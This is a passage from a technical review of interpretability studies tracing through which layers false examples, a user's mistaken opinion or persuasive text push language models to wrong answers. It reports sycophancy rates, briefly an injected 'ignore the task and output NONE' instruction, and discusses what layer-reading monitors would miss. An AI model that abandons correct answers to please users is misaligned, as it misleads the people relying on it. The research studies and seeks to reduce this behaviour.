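To find the cause, Halawi and colleagues removed the late attention heads and the late MLPs separately. Without the late heads, GPT-J scored 47.6% with false labels, almost the same as without the late layers altogether. Without the late MLPs it scored 38.0%, barely above the full model. The researchers therefore searched for heads that copy labels from earlier items of the same class. If the prompt labels several vegetables "sport", such a head would attend to those labels when the model reaches "beet". They scored each head $h$ by

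$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i \in \text{same class}} \alpha_i^h \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i \in \text{other classes}} \alpha_i^h$$

where $\alpha_i^h$ is the attention that the head gives to the label of example $i$, and $K$ is the number of labels. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the depth where the accuracy curves separated.

The researchers then zeroed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. They had chosen these heads using a toy dataset, but zeroing them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false labels on the 14 other datasets. Accuracy with true labels fell by only 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads barely narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it. On the toy dataset, the five chosen heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's; for random heads, the difference was close to zero. Halawi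 and colleagues call the chosen heads "false induction heads", after the induction heads that other researchers had found copying repeated patterns.

This is good causal evidence that a few heads cause part of the gap. But most of the gap remained after the ablation, and when only half of the labels were wrong, the same ablation closed just 15% of it. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the responsible components, or that zeroing a head may itself disturb the model. "Late" in GPT-J means after layer 16 of 28, so a monitor at 65% of depth would already be past the point where the false labels began to take effect.

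In a preliminary test, Halawi and colleagues also inserted an instruction to ignore the task and output "NONE". Across eight tasks, GPT-NeoX did better when stopped at layer 20 of 44 than when run to the end. This instruction is closer to an attack than mislabelled film reviews are, but the researchers tested only one model and did not look for the attention heads responsible.

### Stopping early as a safeguard

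If later layers pick up the harmful part of a prompt, stopping before they run should limit the harm. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. It adds a fallback to the usual confidence threshold, $\lambda$. If no layer is confident enough, the system discards the examples or documents that came with the question and answers without them. The researchers choose $\lambda$ on a calibration set, using the loss

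$$\ell_c(\lambda) = \ell(\text{answer with context and early exit}) - \ell(\text{answer without context})$$

which is positive when the context made the answer worse and negative when it helped. A statistical test then selects a threshold that keeps the average loss below a chosen limit $\epsilon$ with high probability.

On most of the datasets, early exit beat the full model over a broad range of thresholds when the examples were wrong. The models included Llama-3-8B, so the effect is not confined to the older models that Halawi and colleagues mostly used. To stop models from relying on memorized datasets, the researchers replaced the labels with unrelated words and explained the code in the instructions (output "river" for world news, for example). A wrong example therefore contradicted an explicit instruction, which makes it easier to say what counts as a mistake.

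At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the method ran 53% fewer layers on average than an earlier procedure that treats helpful context as if it made no difference. The 53% is relative to that procedure, not to the full model. It does not contradict the tiny savings that Wei and colleagues found, because the classification tests here compared only the permitted labels.

The safeguard can reduce accuracy when the context is good. On some datasets, a single threshold kept at least 95% of the benefit from correct examples while still beating the full model on incorrect ones. On others, no threshold did both, and stricter protection reduced that benefit. The guarantee limits only the average loss over a mixture of good and bad context. The researchers found that the loss on bad context alone could exceed the limit, even with the more conservative earlier procedure.

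The method allows exits only from layer 16 of 32 onward, because the models were often confidently wrong in earlier layers. This further weakens it as evidence for late override. Some of the protection also comes from discarding the context, which doesn't depend on any layer being right. In a question-answering test with T5-Large, the system discarded the context on 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones.

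### A user's mistaken opinion

A user's opinion should be a cleaner test than false examples, because it leaves the question unchanged, while false examples can change what the task appears to be. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before MMLU questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models agreed with the user on an average of 63.7% of questions, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of a correct answer is known as sycophancy.

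The researchers then looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each layer, they took the four option letters' logits from the logit lens and placed each option $x$ on a scale from 0 (the lowest of the four) to 1 (the highest):

$$\text{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

Llama's scores were similar with and without the user's opinion up to layer 10 of 32 (31%), then separated at around layers 16 to 19 (50% to 59%). The correct answer began to score higher when the user gave no opinion, but when the user gave one, the user's answer did instead and was dominant from about layer 19. In Qwen the shift came at layer 22 of 28 (79%).

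Wang and colleagues report that when the user gave an opinion, Llama did not strongly prefer the correct answer at any layer. The opinion seems to have prevented the correct answer from taking the lead, rather than overturning it as the paper's title suggests. A monitor that read the option letters before layer 16 would have found no clear favourite, with or without the user's opinion.

The patching experiment does not settle where the change originates. Wang and colleagues swapped internal states between runs with and without the opinion. Inserting the no-opinion state into the opinion run reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. They made the swap at the layer where the two runs' predictions differed most, which they report as layer 32 of 32 in Llama and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen. (Elsewhere the paper puts Llama's peak at around layer 23.) Only the final normalization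 and the unembedding follow layer 32, so replacing the vector there largely replaces the answer. One would therefore expect a figure near 47%, since Llama agreed with 46% to 49% of opinions when users also described their expertise. Swaps at layers 16 to 19 would have given better evidence of the change's origin.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives a better example of a reversal. Its prompts suggest a wrong answer and attribute it to people of differing authority. When the source was a board-certified physician, the wrong answer overtook the correct one and stayed ahead from layer 17 of 32 (53%) in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 of 42 (67%) in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 of 36 (81%) in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma, the probabilities stayed close to those from a prompt without the suggestion until layer 28, where the correct answer's probability collapsed. Less authoritative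 sources produced no crossover. Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise changed no model's rate of agreement by more than 4.4 points, so the two studies' findings conflict on whether models respond to authority.

A crossover in the logit lens also shows when the wrong answer becomes readable, which can be later than its cause. In a worked example from *Not Just RLHF* (2026), patching shows that social pressure has already corrupted the model's state one layer before the wrong answer takes the lead. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise finds that the user's opinion enters the last token's residual stream before the model retrieves an answer.

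*Not Just RLHF* also describes a way to distinguish a weakened answer from a replaced one. The researchers train a probe to read the correct letter from ordinary runs, then apply it unchanged to runs under pressure. If its accuracy falls to 25%, which is chance on a four-way question, the signal has faded. If accuracy falls below 25%, the probe is picking wrong answers more often than chance would, which suggests that the pressure has replaced the correct answer with another.

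### Eight examples with the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports the largest reversal. The task was to label short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as "dog" or "cat". Before a description of a dog, the model saw eight examples all labelled "cat". Six models with up to 8 billion parameters were correct 0% to 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had a balanced mix of labels.

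Liu applied the logit lens to the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. At layers 9 to 11 (56% to 69% of the model's depth), "dog" led "cat" on about 100% of the test items, even with eight "cat" labels in the prompt. By layer 14 (88%), "dog" led on 0%. Taken at face value, this is what the override view predicts, since the model has the right answer on nearly every item and then loses it within a few layers. A probe trained on the model's final answers might still predict the change, but a logit lens at layer 10 would show the opposite of the answer the user receives.

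The control condition complicates this reading, because accuracy with balanced labels also stood at about 100% in layers 9 to 11 and then fell to 49%. About half of the decline occurred without any misleading pattern in the examples. Liu's test items were also all dogs, because the experiment measured resistance to the "cat" label. If the lens at those layers simply favoured the word "dog", it would score 100% even if the model had not classified anything. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions removes any such bias. The comparison does remove it from the 49-point difference at the end, but it doesn't show that the middle layers had computed the correct answer. Running the lens on descriptions of cats would test that claim. Liu did reverse the labels and the test items in a separate experiment on Pythia models and saw the same collapse, but recorded only the final answers.

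The causal results also suggest that the reversal started earlier. Liu copied the output of attention layers at the last token from a run with balanced labels into a run with eight "cat" labels. Patching five layers restored 89.2% of the lost probability of "dog". In order of importance, they were layers 14, 9, 15, 7 and 10 (at 88%, 56%, 94%, 44% and 63% of the model's depth). Layer 14 alone restored only 6.7%, and the top three together restored 41.9%. The late layers therefore contributed to the reversal but did not produce it alone, because attention in the middle layers was already bringing in the influence of the "cat" labels while the lens still showed "dog" ahead.

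In Pythia-1B, which also has 16 layers, the cause was in even earlier layers. Patching layers 7, 10 and 11 (44%, 63% and 69% of the way through the model) restored 98.4% of the difference, and layer 7 alone restored 47.8%. Four of the model's 128 heads were enough to restore 87.6%. Yet zeroing the heads that most directly promoted "cat" did not bring "dog" back, apparently because other heads can do the same thing. Zeroing them also lowered accuracy with balanced labels.

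Liu also questions whether copying one false label explains such failures. When the eight examples were labelled with a mix of nonsense words ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"), four models gave 42% to 67% of their probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to "dog". There was no single label to copy, so Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as the complete list of permitted answers. If so, the models may be following the prompt too literally, and "cat" is a reasonable guess after eight "cat" labels. One correctly labelled "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last but made no difference when it came first.

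### Shared heads in larger models

All of these experiments infer what a model has worked out from which answer leads. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked instead for a signal that a statement is false, and asked whether it is present when a user makes a false claim. The study covers twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its average output at the last token changed between two sets of prompts:

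$$w_h = \left\lVert W_O\,(\bar v_h^{+} - \bar v_h^{-}) \right\rVert$$

where $\bar v_h^{+}$ and $\bar v_h^{-}$ are the head's average value vectors on the two sets. One comparison was between users who stated a wrong answer and users who stated a right one. The other was between false and true statements with no user opinion involved. Pandey ranked the heads separately for each comparison, on different facts, and compared the tops of the two lists.

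The lists had 40% to 87% of their heads in common, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, and in Llama-3.1-70B 57 of the top 72, where chance would give about one. Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads evidently help Gemma resist a mistaken user, but it can still judge isolated statements without them. Zeroing the shared heads had the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every mistaken user to begin with and did so 61 points less often afterwards.

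Pandey concludes that sycophantic models register the error and agree anyway. The overlap supports part of this, since the same heads respond to false statements with and without social pressure. But the head rankings average over all prompts with a wrong opinion, including those where the model disagreed with the user. The error signal could be strong when the model disagrees and weak when it agrees. To show that a model registered the error and then overrode it, Pandey would need to find the signal in the trials that ended in agreement.

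Training can change the behaviour without removing these heads. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training. It agreed with mistaken users 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for the older model, yet the two models shared 51 of their top 72 heads. When Pandey removed the direction associated with sycophancy from the residual stream, agreement rose by 27 points in the newer model and by 10.5 in the older one.

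### What three models can show about scale

Pandey also used the logit lens to look for a late reversal in three models of different sizes. At every layer, Pandey measured the log-odds between the model's answer and its opposite, averaged them separately over trials where the model corrected the user and trials where it agreed, and calculated the gap between the two averages. The "excess" is how far the gap's peak exceeds its value at the output.

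| Model | Largest gap | Gap at the output | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 at layer 19 of 26 (73%) | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 at layer 30 of 32 (94%) | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 at layer 80 of 80 (100%) | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the peaks in the two smaller models as a correct answer that forms and is then overturned, and suggests that in the largest model this process is spread over many layers. The measure can't establish that an answer was overturned, because it compares groups of trials and doesn't follow any one trial from layer to layer. If the log-odds refer to the same two words throughout, a wide gap at layer 19 means that the trials ending in agreement already differed from the others, by more than they would at the output, which looks more like an early decision than a late reversal. If the log-odds refer to whichever answer each trial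 ended with, a general lean towards "no" at that depth could create the same peak, much as a lean towards "dog" could in Liu's experiment.

The series provides little evidence about the effect of size, because its three models come from three companies, with different training data and architectures, and there is only one model of each size. It shows that a peak before the output isn't universal, but the cause could be size, training data or architecture. Pandey's collection includes Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and running the same measure on all three would be a fairer test. The closest test so far comes from Halawi and colleagues, who tested four Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with false examples. Stopping early beat the full model on 11 or 12 of 16 datasets at every size.

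Late MLPs can have large effects on whether a big model agrees with the user. In the 80-layer Qwen2.5-72B, Pandey ablated 16 MLPs one at a time and measured the gap between the logits for agreeing and disagreeing. None of the eight between layers 10 and 45 (13% and 56% of depth) moved the gap by more than 0.60. Ablating the MLP at layer 78 (98%) moved it by 4.70, and ablating the one at layer 70 (88%) moved it by 1.72 in the opposite direction. Some late MLPs in this model therefore push it toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing, by enough to decide a close case. Pandey did not report how often removing one of them changed the answer.

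## The case that late changes carry out decisions made earlier

In several of the override experiments, patching found the wrong answer's influence in a layer before the one where the logit lens first showed that answer ahead. A third view treats this gap as the main finding. The lens shows when an answer takes a form the unembedding can use, but whatever determines that answer may have entered the residual stream many layers earlier. If so, the late heads that seem to overturn a correct answer only carry out a change that earlier layers had already determined.

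In a loose sense, late changes carry out earlier decisions in every model, because the prompt and the weights always cause the answer. A stricter version of the claim is that, at a depth where the lens shows no sign of the answer, the vector at the final position already contains the information that will determine it.

### A signal the logit lens cannot read

Suppose a 32-layer model has a residual stream with only three entries. The unembedding row for answer A is (1, 0, 0) and the row for B is (0, 1, 0), so the third entry affects neither score. (Real unembeddings also have directions that barely affect any token's score.) A is correct, but the user has suggested B. At layer 12, a head writes the suggestion into the third entry. At layer 20, another component reads that entry and rotates the signal onto B's direction by adding (0, 3, −3):

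$$(1,0,0)\;\xrightarrow{\text{layer 12}}\;(1,0,3)\;\xrightarrow{\text{layer 20}}\;(1,3,0)$$

The last column of the table gives the recovery from patching in the stream from a run without the suggestion. That stream stays at (1, 0, 0) throughout.

| After layer | Stream | Logits of A and B | Lens favours | Recovery from patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (34%) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 and 0 | A | 0% |
| 12 (38%) | (1, 0, 3) | 1 and 0 | A | 100% |
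| 19 (59%) | (1, 0, 3) | 1 and 0 | A | 100% |
| 20 (63%) | (1, 3, 0) | 1 and 3 | B | 100% |

The final normalization would rescale both logits together and leave their order unchanged. Patching after layer 11 has no effect, because the two streams are still identical and layer 12 then writes the suggestion as before. Patching after layer 12 removes the suggestion, and the model answers A. The change therefore appears at layer 20 with the lens but at layer 12 with patching.

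Suppose instead that layer 12 writes nothing and layer 20 reads the suggestion directly from the user's message. The lens readings would be the same in both versions at every layer, but in this one patching before layer 20 would have no effect. Ablating layer 20 would bring back A in both versions, so ablating a late component cannot distinguish them either.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such signals in real models using function vectors. A function vector is the difference between a model's average stream on prompts with worked examples and on prompts without them. Adding one at layer 4 of 32 made Llama-3.1-8B name capital cities correctly 88% of the time. But the logit lens, applied to the steered model, ranked the right token in its top ten at most 7.8% of the time. Running function vectors directly through the unembedding mostly produced unrelated tokens,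 even when the vectors steered the model well.

Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the answer's first token. Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens on the unsteered models, which closed only 1 of 14 gaps between steering and reading. That lens could rescale and shift the vector's individual entries but not rotate the vector, so it would have missed the signal in the toy example too. A small neural network trained as a probe did better, recovering the answer in 5 of the 10 cases where Nadaf tried it.

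### An opinion arrives before an answer

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Sixing Chen, Zhuofan Ying and colleagues looked for the same gap in models that give in to a user's mistaken opinion. They wrote each of a set of science and medicine questions from MMLU in three ways. For example, the plain prompt lists helium as option D, and the model correctly answers "D". The opinion prompt adds that the user believes the answer is B, hydrogen, and the model answers "B". The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but exchanges the letters of the two options, so the model correctly answers "B". Both altered prompts change the answer, but only the opinion prompt does so through the user's opinion. Anything specific to that prompt is therefore likely to concern the opinion rather than the ordinary work of finding an answer and its letter.

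The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly, including after label swaps, and then got wrong when the user suggested a wrong option. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at least one wrong suggestion changed the model's answer on 32.8% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

Through the first 17 of Llama's 32 layers (53%; layers 0 to 16 in the paper's numbering), the logit lens gave each of the four letters a probability of about 25%. After that, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply in the plain run, and the probability of the user's letter rose sharply in the opinion run. So on average, the correct letter did not take the lead in the opinion run and later lose it.

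The researchers then copied the last token's stream from the plain run into each of the other two, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, this had almost no effect up to the 17th layer, but within the next two layers it restored about two-thirds or more of the original preference. In the opinion run, recovery began at around the 13th layer (41% of the model's depth). So for about four layers, the stream contained information that pushed the model towards the user's answer while the lens showed four equally likely letters. The researchers call the early step "opinion registration" and the later one "answer retrieval". They report the same order in Mistral-7B, where retrieval began after the 18th of 32 layers (56%), and in Gemma-2-9B, where it began after the 28th of 42 (67%).

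Patching individual heads revealed two groups. After the 17th layer, the heads that mattered for the label swap also mattered for the opinion, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two effects. Before that layer, some heads had a strong effect in the opinion run but little in the label-swapped run, and the correlation was 0.26. This low correlation is weak evidence by itself, because these heads hardly affected the label swap, so there was little to correlate. Probes showed a clearer contrast in the opinion run, where a probe could read the user's letter from the early heads' output but was much worse at reading the correct one. From the late heads' output, it could read whichever letter the model was about to give.

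Zeroing one of these early "opinion heads" raised Llama's accuracy on the opinion prompts by up to 44 points and lowered it on the plain prompts by at most 6. Replacing the outputs of the top four heads with those from the plain run cut agreement with the user on the selected questions from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma the signal was spread over more heads, and replacing the outputs of ten cut agreement to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. Pandey's ablation in Gemma-2-2B instead made the model agree more. Sixing Chen and colleagues think Pandey's heads probably respond to whether a statement is true, because Pandey found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones.

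### What the opinion heads carry

The researchers found mostly the same heads when they changed the form of the opinion. On TriviaQA, where the model answers in its own words and there are no option letters to copy, 8 of the top 10 early heads were the same as on MMLU, and the early heads' effects correlated at 0.85. The overlap was also 8 of 10 when the user proposed a wrong answer after the model had already given the right one, and when the user described an option without using any of its words, for example calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. None of Llama's top ten opinion heads met the standard tests for an induction head, so they differ from the label-copying heads that Halawi and colleagues found.

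An opinion head might write the user's answer itself or only a reference to it, such as "the option the user named". The researchers tested this by copying a head's output from one TriviaQA question into an unrelated one. Copying the output of late retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer much more likely in the second. Opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect, which suggests that they mostly write a reference that makes sense only within its own prompt. Later heads then have to look up the answer it refers to.

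When a user asks "Are you sure?" without proposing an alternative, the model has no other answer to refer to. In Llama, only 4 of the top 10 early heads were the same in this case, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Several of the heads specific to this prompt strongly encoded the model's original correct answer after the user's challenge. The researchers infer that these heads suppress the answer, although the probes show only that it is present in the heads' output. This is closer to an override than anything in the other formats because the model had already stated the right answer, but these heads still come before retrieval. The result rests mainly on Llama, which changed its answer on 38.6% of questions. Mistral did so on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%, which left too few cases to analyse.

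Instruction tuning seems to strengthen an opinion signal that the base model already has. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B shares seven of its top ten early heads and nine of its top ten late heads with the tuned model. The late heads had almost the same average effect in both versions (0.117 and 0.118), but the effect of the tuned model's ten strongest early heads was more than twice what it was in the base model (0.116 against 0.051).

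These experiments show that a cause of the wrong answer reaches the final position early. They do not quite show that the model decides early, because it could represent an opinion without adopting it. The experiments used only questions where the model changed its answer to match the opinion. If the opinion heads write an equally strong signal when the model keeps its answer, something else must determine whether the answer changes, possibly in the later layers. Running the same patches on questions where the model kept its answer would help show whether this is the case.

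### From persuasive text to a changed answer

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a similar division of labour in models from four families when they used passages that argue for a wrong option (*How LLMs Are Persuaded*). A few attention heads, which they call decision heads, copy whichever option they attend to. The strongest in the 32-layer version of Llama-3 was head 24 in layer 17, a little past the middle. Restoring only this head's attention weights from a run without the passage raised the correct option's probability by 42.1 points on average, compared with 47.3 points for restoring its whole output. Most of the passage's effect through this head therefore came from changing what the head attended to.

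That attention depends largely on a single direction in the vectors at the option tokens. Heads several layers earlier attend to keywords in the passage and change the options' values along this direction. When the researchers patched those earlier layers but held the decision heads' attention fixed, most of the effect on the answer disappeared. This is direct evidence that the early heads affect the answer through the later ones. Sixing Chen and colleagues did not test this link because they measured the two groups separately.

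In this study, however, the early signal is at the option tokens. The last token's stream showed little sign of any particular option until the decision head ran. The persuasion result therefore supports the loose version of the view better than the strict one, because the cause exists in earlier layers but reaches the last token only when a head near the middle of the stack moves it there.

The correct option also remained distinguishable at the option tokens. Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the decision heads that used this information. It raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points and preserved at least 95% of decisions on neutral prompts. As in the work on stated opinions, they traced the mechanism only on examples where the model had changed its answer.

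### Similar replies from separable states

Models can also agree with users in similar words while their internal states differ. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to play a person who agrees out of warmth, for social reward or to avoid conflict, and gave it 948 situations with pressure to agree. Judging from the replies alone, a language model identified which of five instructions had produced them 57.8% of the time, against 20% by chance, but it identified the conflict-avoiding replies only 18.7% of the time.

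Linear probes distinguished the three modes perfectly at every layer tested, starting from layer 14 (36% of the way through the 42 layers, counting from 0). The logit lens showed almost no difference between each mode and a neutral instruction up to layer 22 (55%). The differences then grew quickly and peaked at layers 32 and 33 (79% and 81%).

Jain and colleagues interpret the peak as the point where the model commits to an output. But the differences had almost vanished by layer 40 (98%). So at the first token of the reply, all three modes gave nearly the same prediction as the neutral instruction, and most of the difference the lens detected at the peak did not reach the output.

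The probe could have separated the modes perfectly by recognizing the instructions, which used different words, even if the model had not yet chosen how to agree. The researchers therefore wrote 80 situations with no instruction and trained new probes, which distinguished the modes 96.7% of the time at layer 18 (45%). But each mode had its own kind of situation, such as a possible promotion or a hostile colleague, and the new probes may have detected that instead. Probes trained on the original prompts scored 35% on the new situations at layer 18, close to the 33% expected from guessing. When the two sets of activations were standardized separately, they scored 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22.

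Separation between the modes also doesn't prove that the model uses the difference. Removing the 32 directions that best captured each mode had at most about 6% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer's output, after allowing for the effect of removing random directions.

Models also differ in how separately they represent two kinds of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on factual cases had an AUROC of 0.91 on those cases but only 0.61 on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the corresponding figures were 0.98 and 0.91. These probes read the end of finished replies, so they cannot show when the model decided to agree.

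### The same behaviour through two lenses

If the early signal is hard to read only because of its form, a better lens might read it. The tuned lens sometimes makes a large difference. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that, in a model that turns "best of times" into "worst", the tuned lens made the relevant components readable from layer 3, while the logit lens showed them only at layers 9 to 11. But an earlier reading may only reflect the tuned lens's bias towards the eventual answer, as *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also notes. In another setting, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no sign that switching to a tuned lens significantly changed its results, though this check used one training run and 100 prompts.

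For sycophancy, the two lenses give similar dates. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, trained tuned lenses for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At each layer they measured

$$\Delta L = \text{logit(answer without the suggestion)} - \text{logit(sycophantic answer)}$$

Without a suggestion, this gap stayed near zero through Qwen's early and middle layers and then rose sharply. With a suggestion, it had shifted towards the suggested answer by the final layer. Feng and colleagues report that results from Llama and Gemma support the Qwen results. The logit lens also showed no preference among the letters in Llama and Gemma until more than halfway through the layers, although that study used different prompts.

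The tuned lens therefore does not seem to reveal the opinion signal that patching detects. This is probably because Feng and colleagues trained it on general text, where it would rarely have learned to turn "the option the user named" into a letter. A lens trained on prompts with opinions might do this, since probes were able to decode the user's letter from the opinion heads.

Step-by-step reasoning makes it harder to say what counts as "earlier", because the answer a model favours can change as it writes. Feng and colleagues split each written chain of reasoning into ten parts and used the tuned lens to see which answer the model would favour if it stopped after each part. When the model ended up agreeing with the suggestion both with and without reasoning, its lean towards that answer grew as the reasoning went on. In other cases, the lean reversed. The researchers had grouped the cases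 by whether reasoning changed the final answer, which partly accounts for the reversals but not for the growing lean.

Reasoning can also change the outcome considerably. When a professor supposedly backed a wrong option, Qwen abandoned 83.9% of its correct answers for that option without reasoning, but only 20.7% with reasoning. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning raised the share from 16.0% to 25.1%.

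The model uses all its layers to produce each token of the reasoning, and the early layers at later positions then process that token. So even if the late heads at the answer position only carry out a decision, late layers at previous positions may have helped to make it by selecting words in the reasoning.

### What the late layers still do

On this view, the switch itself still happens in the later layers. Before the retrieval heads run, the stream contains a reference to the user's answer, which these heads must resolve into a letter or word that the unembedding can use. They do the same for correct answers, so a monitor that only checks whether they are active would not distinguish agreement from ordinary answering. Retrieval is also only modestly late, since in Llama and Mistral it begins just past half depth, well before the last third.

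The evidence on stated opinions comes from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on factual questions with short answers and a single opinion in the prompt. Sixing Chen and colleagues did not test larger models or extended dialogue. The architecture allows a late head to fetch the decisive information straight from the prompt, as layer 20 could have done in the toy example. Opinions reach the final position early in these models, but information that triggers a different behaviour may not, so that behaviour would need its own patching experiment.

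## Whether the last layers change the choice or only its confidence

Most of the evidence so far concerns which answer the model ranks first, but a language model does not always output that answer. Chat systems usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so a late layer can affect behaviour without changing the order of the answers. For example, if three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a component in the last layer halves all three, the order stays the same but the first token's probability falls from about 67% to 51%.

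| Token | Before: logit, probability | After: logit, probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 67% | 1, 51% |
| B | 1, 24% | 0.5, 31% |
| C | 0, 9% | 0, 19% |

A still leads, so greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, would give the same output, but sampling would produce C about twice as often. The relative change is larger for rarer behaviour. Suppose a model has only two possible replies and gives the unwanted one 0.1% of the time. Halving the logits raises that to about 3%, or from one in a thousand samples to about thirty, and a monitor that checks only which reply is most likely would not detect the change.

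### Neurons that raise or lower particular tokens

Some MLP neurons raise or lower the logits of a small group of tokens. A prediction neuron raises them by adding a fixed vector to the stream that aligns with those tokens' unembedding rows, while a suppression neuron lowers them with a vector that points away from those rows. Either kind can change which token has the highest logit if it moves a logit by more than the top token's lead.

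Wes Gurnee and others proposed these categories for GPT-2 in 2024, and later work has found such neurons in newer models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) took its OLMo-7B examples from the last layers because these neurons tend to appear there. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same block of layers several times, and in most of them these neurons were mainly in the final layers, which run only once. Both findings are based on the neurons' weights, which show which tokens a neuron could promote or suppress but not how often it determines the outcome.

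*Darkness Visible* measured how the last MLP of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small changes the model's predictions. Ten of that MLP's 3,072 neurons mainly suppress wrong candidates, and zeroing them raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 1.3%. The MLP as a whole had a much larger effect. On 77,950 tokens, seven other neurons that respond to predictable text were all active. On those tokens, the MLP moved the correct next token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, so even in predictable text it changed whether the top prediction was right on about one token in seven. Although this made the top prediction right more often, the MLP lowered the correct token's average probability by 2 percentage points over the same tokens. The test used ordinary encyclopedia text, where the top candidates are often close, so it is a poor guide to how often a last MLP would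 reverse a clear preference.

### Heads that suppress a copied word

Attention heads can also act against particular tokens. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. Layer labels start at 0, so this head is in the 11th of 12 layers (92% depth). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. At the last token, L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love", leaving more probability for "war".

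The head's weights match this description. When McDougall and colleagues gave the head a single predicted token as input, it attended most strongly to the same token in the context for 95.72% of the vocabulary. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most. In real web text, this was true in 78.24% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

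To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything else it does. They kept its output only for the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part that lowered each of those tokens' own logits. They then compared this stripped-down head with one whose direct contribution they had replaced by an average:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

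where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions. The result was 76.9%. Restricting the attention alone preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting the output alone preserved 81.1%, so most of what the description misses is in the output. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

Copy suppression can change the top prediction, but L10H7 responds to a prediction that earlier layers have already made. If an ablation removes the component that was copying "love", the head has nothing to suppress, which is one reason models partly compensate for ablations. Suppression doesn't always correct a mistake. When GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary gave the milk to", other heads copy the right answer, "John", and L10H7 lowers its score.

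Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used the same kind of sentence to test whether one head can change which name a model ranks higher. They studied three sizes of Pythia, whose training checkpoints are all public. Early in training, these models rank the repeated name higher, which is wrong. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-160M ranked the right name above the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts. In the fully trained model, one head puts 93% of its attention on the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. At step 2,000, the same head put less than 1% of its attention on that name.

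The researchers copied the trained head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. They also took the fully trained model and replaced the head's output with an average. Accuracy in the table is the share of prompts on which the right name scored higher than the repeated one.

| Model | Layer of the head | Early model: logit gap before and after the transplant | Early model: accuracy after | Trained model: accuracy without the head |
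|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9 of 12 (75%) | −0.75, +0.85 | 69% | 78% |
| Pythia-410M | 13 of 24 (54%) | −0.70, +1.88 | 89% | 90% |
| Pythia-1B | 12 of 16 (75%) | −0.54, +0.98 | 81% | 99% |

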